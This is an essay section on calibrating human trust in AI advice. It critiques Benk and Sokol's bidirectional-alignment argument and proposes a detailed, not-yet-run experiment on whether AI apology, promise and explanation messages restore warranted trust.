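Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol make a more general case against calibration in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, published in October 2026. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is in fact shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. A typical study would record appropriate reliance because the hiker followed correct advice, but it would not examine whether the hiker should have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

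Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction between small worlds and large worlds. In a small-world problem, people know the options and possible outcomes, and can at least in principle find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem, some of this is unknowable, and people may not know what they want. They argue that calibration rests on three assumptions that hold only in small worlds. Someone must be able to say which outputs are correct. The standard of correctness must stay the same, although talking to an AI can change a person's goals. And the person must already have settled on the goals and options, so that they only have to decide whether to accept the advice.

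Benk and Sokol also regard trusting an AI with a decision as only one way to deal with uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit listed others, such as adopting a rule, taking a small reversible step, or presuming that something is true until there is a reason to reconsider. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people choose a strategy and work out their goals and options, with the person and the system each adjusting to the other, which they call "bidirectional alignment". They do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

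The hiking example does not quite support the argument. The tool was reliable at finding the shorter path, but the hiker needed a safe one. Lee and See define trust by the person's goal, so a hiker who expected the tool to get them through a storm safely overtrusted it. Measuring calibration by task type would detect this overtrust, because the hiker's forecast of how often the tool's routes are safe in a storm would be too high. The example shows that researchers can choose the wrong benchmark, a serious but fixable problem.

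The objection is stronger for decisions such as whether to move to another city for a job. Nobody can say how often an assistant gives the right answer, because nobody observes the life the person would have had otherwise, and the person may want different things after moving. Researchers could still check parts of the advice, such as whether it got the rents right or overlooked an obvious option. They could also ask people to write down their goals before consulting the assistant, then judge its advice by both those goals and their later ones. If the two judgments differ, researchers can't use calibration to decide which goals should count.

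Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that researchers only need a better formal model, such as Guo and colleagues' comparison with an ideal decision-maker. They answer that such a model works only when someone has already specified the options and the value of each outcome. They are right, but nearly every trust repair experiment meets that condition. To script a failure, researchers must already know facts such as whether a box has the right number or a road has a pothole. The objection therefore does little to undermine calibration within these experiments, but it limits what the results can show about an assistant that advises people on how to live.

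Their point about strategies applies even in small worlds. After the navigation app sends a driver to a closed bridge, the driver might decide to follow it everywhere except across bridges, or might test it on a Sunday, when being late does not matter. Both are sensible responses that don't require the driver to change their forecast of the app's overall accuracy. An experiment that only lets people accept or reject each output would record the first strategy as lower compliance and might miss the caution in the second.

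Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by how well its structure reflects the person's goals and whether the strategy was appropriate, but they do not offer a measure to replace calibration. They concede that few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success, even if the reasoning behind it was sound.

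## An experiment that could show whether restored trust is warranted

In a scripted experiment, researchers can show two groups the same repair message, improve the system for only one group, and test whether people come to treat the two systems differently. If trust recovers equally in both groups after people have watched the system perform, reliability did not cause the recovery, and the restored trust is unwarranted. The design that follows is a proposal assembled from earlier studies, and researchers have not yet run it.

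### Nine groups

Participants decide whether each road photograph shows a pothole. They give their own answer, see the system's answer, give a final answer and then learn which answer was right, in the same order as in *Adjust for Trust*. A pilot study sets the difficulty so that people get about 75 percent right without help.

The system starts reliable and then gets worse. After this failure, participants see an apology, a promise, a specific explanation or no repair message, and continue with 40 more photographs. The table shows the share of photographs the system gets right.

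| Groups | First 20 photographs | Next 20 | Message | Last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with an improved system | 90% | 60% | None, apology, promise or explanation | 90% |
| Four with an unimproved system | 90% | 60% | None, apology, promise or explanation | 60% |
| One without a failure | 90% | 90% | None | 90% |

The apology might read "I'm sorry about my recent mistakes", and the promise "I promise to make fewer mistakes from now on". The explanation would give a cause and a remedy, such as "A faulty update caused my recent mistakes, and engineers have restored the earlier version." Pareek and colleagues varied only the middle of their messages. The AI always began by acknowledging that trust had fallen and ended by hoping that participants could trust it again. Researchers could use the same structure, and show everyone else a neutral notice of similar length so that all nine groups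 get the same pause.

The group without a failure shows how people treat a 90 percent reliable system whose reliability has never dropped. If they expect it to be right only 80 percent of the time, the same forecast in the improved groups does not mean that the repair fell short.

Two groups that read the same message have had the same experience until the next photograph appears, so their forecasts straight after the message should differ only by chance. The groups cannot both be well calibrated. If both expect 75 percent, one is 15 points too low and the other 15 points too high. A message can still make it easier for people to learn from what they see next.

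Someone who thinks the explanation is as likely to be true as false should expect the system to be right 75 percent of the time, halfway between the 90 percent expected if it was repaired and the 60 percent expected if it wasn't. If the system gets nine of the next ten photographs right, the probability that engineers repaired it rises to 91 percent, and the forecast should rise to 87 percent. If it gets only six right, that probability falls to 4 percent and the forecast should fall to 61 percent. A bare apology gives people no description of how a repaired system would perform, so a new mistake neither confirms nor contradicts it.

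### When to ask for forecasts

Participants answer the question "How many of the system's next 20 answers will be right?" five times: after the first 20 photographs, after the failure, straight after the message, halfway through the last 40 photographs, and at the end.

The third forecast has to come before any new mistake. *When Robots Say No* points out that in experiments with repeated failures, the next failure may come before trust has had time to recover. Naderi and colleagues measured trust both straight after the robot's apology and after a short pause for reflection, and the pause made almost no difference (65.6 and 65.2 points in the delivery task). A measurement straight after the message therefore seems to capture more than a reaction that fades within minutes, but it cannot show how new evidence would change the message's effect.

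Asking for forecasts could change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) had 40 students decide which of two squares contained more dots. Students were right 79 percent of the time when they simply chose a side, 71 percent when they had to choose between answers such as "definitely left" and "maybe left", and 80 percent when they rated their confidence after choosing. Researchers should therefore ask for forecasts between sets of photographs, not while people are making decisions.

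In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), Double and Birney found that the word "confident" in a rating question was enough to change people's performance, and that rephrasing the question removed the effect. A question about the next 20 answers avoids the word.

Experiments with AI advice also provide some direct evidence that asking people to rate their trust has little effect on their reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, people who rated their trust after every question accepted 34.8 percent of wrong advice that contradicted them, compared with 37.2 percent among people who gave no ratings. The rates of rejecting right advice were also close (40.7 and 42.0 percent). But making a forecast straight after an apology may have a larger effect, because it prompts people to consider whether the apology means anything. Researchers can check this by leaving out the middle three forecasts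 for a random part of each group and comparing that part's reliance with the rest of the group's.

### Standards to set before collecting data

Researchers should decide in advance which reliability counts as the standard. In this design it is the system's current reliability, 90 or 60 percent. To keep the totals from varying by chance, they can script exactly 36 or 24 correct answers among the last 40 and shuffle the order for each participant.

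They should also work out which forecasts the evidence supports. Under a uniform prior, someone who counts only the last 40 answers should forecast 88 percent for the improved system and 60 percent for the other. Someone who counts all 80 should forecast 82 and 67 percent. Both ways of counting are reasonable, so the acceptable gap should allow for either.

There is also a practical reason to use a gap of ten points. When participants disagree with the system, they do better by following it only if it is more accurate than they are, which in this task means more than 75 percent accurate. A forecast within ten points of the true accuracy is at least 80 percent for the improved system and at most 70 percent for the unimproved one, so it leads to the right choice in both cases.

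That choice can depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, they will disagree with the improved system on about 12 of the last 40 photographs, and it will be right on nine of them. They will disagree with the unimproved system on about 18, and it will be right on six. If both kinds of error do equal harm, people should follow the improved system and keep their own answers with the unimproved one. But if accepting wrong advice does more than three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, they should keep their own answers with the improved system too, and a message that persuades them to switch makes things worse.

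### The main test

A good repair message raises reliance only where the system has improved. Following Guo and colleagues, researchers can measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person switches to the system's answer. They then compare each message with no message, separately for the improved and unimproved systems. The results in this table are invented.

| Message | Reliance, improved system | Reliance, unimproved system | Effect of message, improved | Effect of message, unimproved | Difference between effects |
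|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% | – | – | – |
| Apology | 65% | 50% | +15 | +15 | 0 |
| Promise | 60% | 30% | +10 | −5 | +15 |
| Explanation | 65% | 35% | +15 | 0 | +15 |

The apology only makes people more willing to follow the system. If they follow the extra advice more or less at random, they make 0.9 more correct decisions out of 40 when the system has improved and 0.9 fewer when it hasn't. The apology is therefore worth showing only if the system is more likely than not to have improved. In an experiment with only the improved groups, the apology would appear as good as the explanation.

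The explanation and the promise both pass the test, but a third of the promise's difference comes from people becoming warier of the system that broke it. This is plausible because, according to an experiment that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, a broken promise can reduce trust in a robot more than silence does. The last forecast would show whether people had overreacted, for instance by expecting the unimproved system to be right only 40 percent of the time.

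Comparing percentages can also show a difference where there is none. Suppose an apology lowers everyone's threshold for following advice by half a standard deviation. People who followed the system in 50 percent of disagreements will now follow it in 69 percent, while people who followed it in 5 percent will now follow it in 13 percent. The effects are 19 and 8 points, although the apology lowered both groups' thresholds by the same amount. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with the response criterion from signal detection theory, and be wary of a difference that appears only in percentages.

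Splitting losses as Guo and colleagues do would also show whether a message changed how often people followed the system or which advice they followed. A change in how often they followed it is more likely in this design because the scripted mistakes have no visible cause. If the system instead failed mainly on wet roads, the experiment could test whether an explanation that mentions wet roads helps people find the mistakes.

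### Why ten trials are too few

Pareek and colleagues showed participants ten pictures after the message. If the system's answers are independent, a 60 percent reliable system will get nine or more right about 5 percent of the time, and a 90 percent reliable system will do so about 74 percent of the time. About a quarter of the people with an improved system would therefore see it make at least two mistakes, and might reasonably doubt that it had improved.

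The two systems become easier to tell apart with more trials. This table shows how often each would get at least 80 percent of its answers right.

| Trials after the message | 60% reliable system | 90% reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 93% |
| 20 | 5% | 96% |
| 40 | 0.6% | 98% |

If researchers script the exact number of right answers, every participant will see the intended total, but ten trials are still too few to measure reliance. A person would disagree with the improved system only about three times, and the system would be wrong in fewer than one of those disagreements on average. With 40 trials, there would be about 12 disagreements, including three in which the system would be wrong.

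A long experiment costs more and may tire people. In *Adjust for Trust*, 30 science questions took a median of 15 minutes. At that pace, the 80 photographs in this design would take about 40 minutes.

### Choosing the number of people by simulation

The trials in this experiment are nested in people, so each person makes many decisions, which resemble each other. Someone who distrusts machines will repeatedly reject advice, so 12 decisions from that person contain much less information about a message's effect than one decision from each of 12 people.

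To choose a sample size, researchers can simulate the experiment before running it:

1. They assume an average level of reliance for each group, such as those in the invented table, and a spread between people, ideally from a pilot study.
2. They generate imaginary participants, give each one a personal tendency to follow advice, and draw that person's decisions at random.
3. They analyse the simulated data exactly as they plan to analyse the real data.
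4. They repeat this several thousand times and count how often the analysis detects the difference they built in.

They can then adjust the number of people and trials until the analysis succeeds often enough, usually at least 80 percent of the time. A simulation can also include people who give up halfway and differences between photographs, both of which simple formulas ignore.

A rough calculation of what to expect uses the 15-point difference between the explanation's two effects and assumes that people's underlying reliance has a standard deviation of 20 points.

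| Trials after the message | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 130 |
| 40 | About 75 |
| Unlimited | About 56 |

With 40 trials instead of 10, the experiment needs many fewer participants, but adding more trials helps little because it doesn't reduce the differences between people. Treating every decision as independent would give an estimate of 23 people per group, less than a third of the number needed with 40 trials.

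Testing three messages raises the chance that at least one will appear to work by luck. A standard correction raises the required sample from 75 to about 100 people per group, or 900 in all. Paying them $12 an hour, the rate in *Adjust for Trust*, would cost about $7,200 before fees. The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. With 30 people per group, as in the study by Pareek and colleagues, the proposed experiment would detect the 15-point difference less than half the time.

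The final analysis must also account for the nesting. One option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people and photographs differ along with the effects of the messages. Another is the clustered bootstrap in *Adjust for Trust*, which repeatedly draws people from the data, keeping all of each person's decisions together, and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies. In an example with 200 people who make 20 decisions each, Guo and colleagues instead draw from the 4,000 individual observations. Doing that in a repair experiment could make the results look more certain than they are.

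### Showing that a gap is small

The main test depends partly on showing that the message did not raise reliance on the unimproved system. A non-significant result can't establish this, because a small experiment will often miss a real effect. If such a result were accepted as evidence, researchers could make a message look safe by recruiting fewer people.

In equivalence testing, researchers assume that the gap is too large unless the data show otherwise. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the upper limit and one to rule out a gap below the lower limit. At the 5 percent level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between the limits.

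Suppose the acceptable gap between forecast and reliability is ten points in either direction, and two experiments both find an average gap of +4.

| 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within ten points? |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to +14 | No | No |
| +1 to +7 | Yes | Yes |

The first experiment does not rule out a gap of 14 points, and the second shows slight overtrust that is unlikely to matter, even though the usual reading is that only the second found miscalibration. Overtrust and undertrust can cancel out in an average, so researchers should also report how many people were within ten points.

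For reliance on the unimproved system, only an increase is a problem, so one of the two tests is enough. If researchers accept an increase of up to ten points, at which people would make about 0.6 fewer correct decisions in 40, they need about 60 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a harmless message is harmless. If they accept only five points, they need about 250 per group. They have to choose the limit before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that every message passes.

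### Scripted failures, crowd workers and low stakes

Scripted mistakes may differ from those of real systems, which often fail on photographs that people find hard too. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated AI. Researchers could instead collect answers from a real system and select photographs so that it is right on 90 or 60 percent of them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues took a similar approach with distorted images in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025). They compared a trained AI's answers with earlier answers from six people per image and chose ten images on which people did better, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which both did about equally well. For a repair experiment, researchers would have to make sure that the photographs in the 60 percent set are no harder for people than those in the 90 percent set. Otherwise participants' own accuracy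 would change along with the system's.

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Crowd workers may click through the photographs without caring whether the system has improved, which would hide the benefit of a useful message. Researchers can exclude careless participants, but only for what they did before the message, because excluding people who later fail to remember it could remove different kinds of people from different groups. Even a clear result with crowd workers would not show how much a road inspector would rely on the system, so the experiment would need to be repeated with road inspectors.

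Low stakes are a more serious problem, because people may follow a bad system knowingly. Holstein and colleagues show this with a simple model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. A rational person accepts the AI's answer if:

AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

In one of their conditions, a right answer earned 6 pence. At that rate, and with no penalty for wrong answers, someone who is right 75 percent of the time should accept the answers of a 60 percent reliable system if avoiding the effort of studying a photograph is worth at least 0.9 pence to them. This person may forecast the system's reliability accurately and still look as if an apology had fooled them. Asking people for their own answers first removes much of the temptation to skip the work, though they can still guess. In *Adjust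 for Trust*, participants had to wait ten seconds before entering a first answer, which encouraged them to read the question.

Paying more for correct answers also helps, but many studies offer no such incentive. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Only 47 described both a base payment and a bonus, and researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts.

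Bonuses can also distort behaviour. Holstein and colleagues paid some of their 180 participants extra for correct answers they had worked out themselves. The bonus reduced over-reliance and improved decisions when it applied only to images on which the AI was not confident, but when it applied to every image, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. In a repair experiment, it is safest to pay for correct final answers, whether or not they match the system's, with a small extra payment for accurate forecasts.

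Payment cannot reproduce the risk of an accident. The experiment can show whether a message helps people distinguish an improved system from an unimproved one when they have a modest incentive to try, but not how readily they would follow either system in a fire.

### False messages

In the unimproved groups, the researchers give participants an explanation they know is false and a promise they know the system will break. Earlier experiments have included similar messages, such as the delivery robots' assurances in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*. Pareek and colleagues staged their model update, but the only debriefing they mention is about the invented shapes.

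The direct harm in the pothole task would be small. At ten cents per right answer, the apology in the invented results would cost each person with an unimproved system about nine cents, which the researchers can refund. A worse harm would be people going home believing that a system repaired itself when it did not, particularly if they use similar systems at work. The researchers should tell every participant afterwards that the mistakes were scripted, which statements were false, and why the experiment needed them. They should also let participants withdraw their data.

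Researchers could reduce the deception by telling everyone at the start that the system's statements may be untrue, though this would probably make people more sceptical than they are in daily life. Alternatively, they could replace the software in every group and have the system say only that engineers have installed a new version. This statement would be true for everyone, but the new version would be better in only half of the groups. Software updates often turn out this way, so the truthful experiment may also be more realistic. Researchers would still need the false promise, however, to find out what empty promises do.

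### A cheaper version

A laboratory that already runs trust repair experiments can learn a good deal by adding one forecast question and one group whose system does not improve. Pareek and colleagues' experiment would have needed 180 people in each task instead of 150. The new group would read that engineers had updated the model, but the AI would stay at 20 percent accuracy. At the end, everyone would answer, "How many of the AI's next ten labels will be right?"

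If participants make only one forecast, it should come after the new evidence, because straight after the message the improved and unimproved groups have seen the same things and have no reason to answer differently. Ten trials are acceptable here because accuracy rates of 20 and 80 percent are far apart. Even if participants can judge only the five familiar pictures, they will see the AI get about one right in one group and about four in the other.

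The best answers are about two labels for the new group and eight for the others. If the new group expects five, it overtrusts the AI by 30 points. With 30 people whose forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 90 percent confidence interval is about plus or minus six points, so the experiment would almost certainly detect a gap that large.

It would not show that the message caused the gap, since people might expect five right labels from this AI even if it had never announced an update. Testing that would require one more group of 30, with no message and an AI that stays at 20 percent. Together with the two groups that Pareek and colleagues already had, this would complete the crossed design for a single message.
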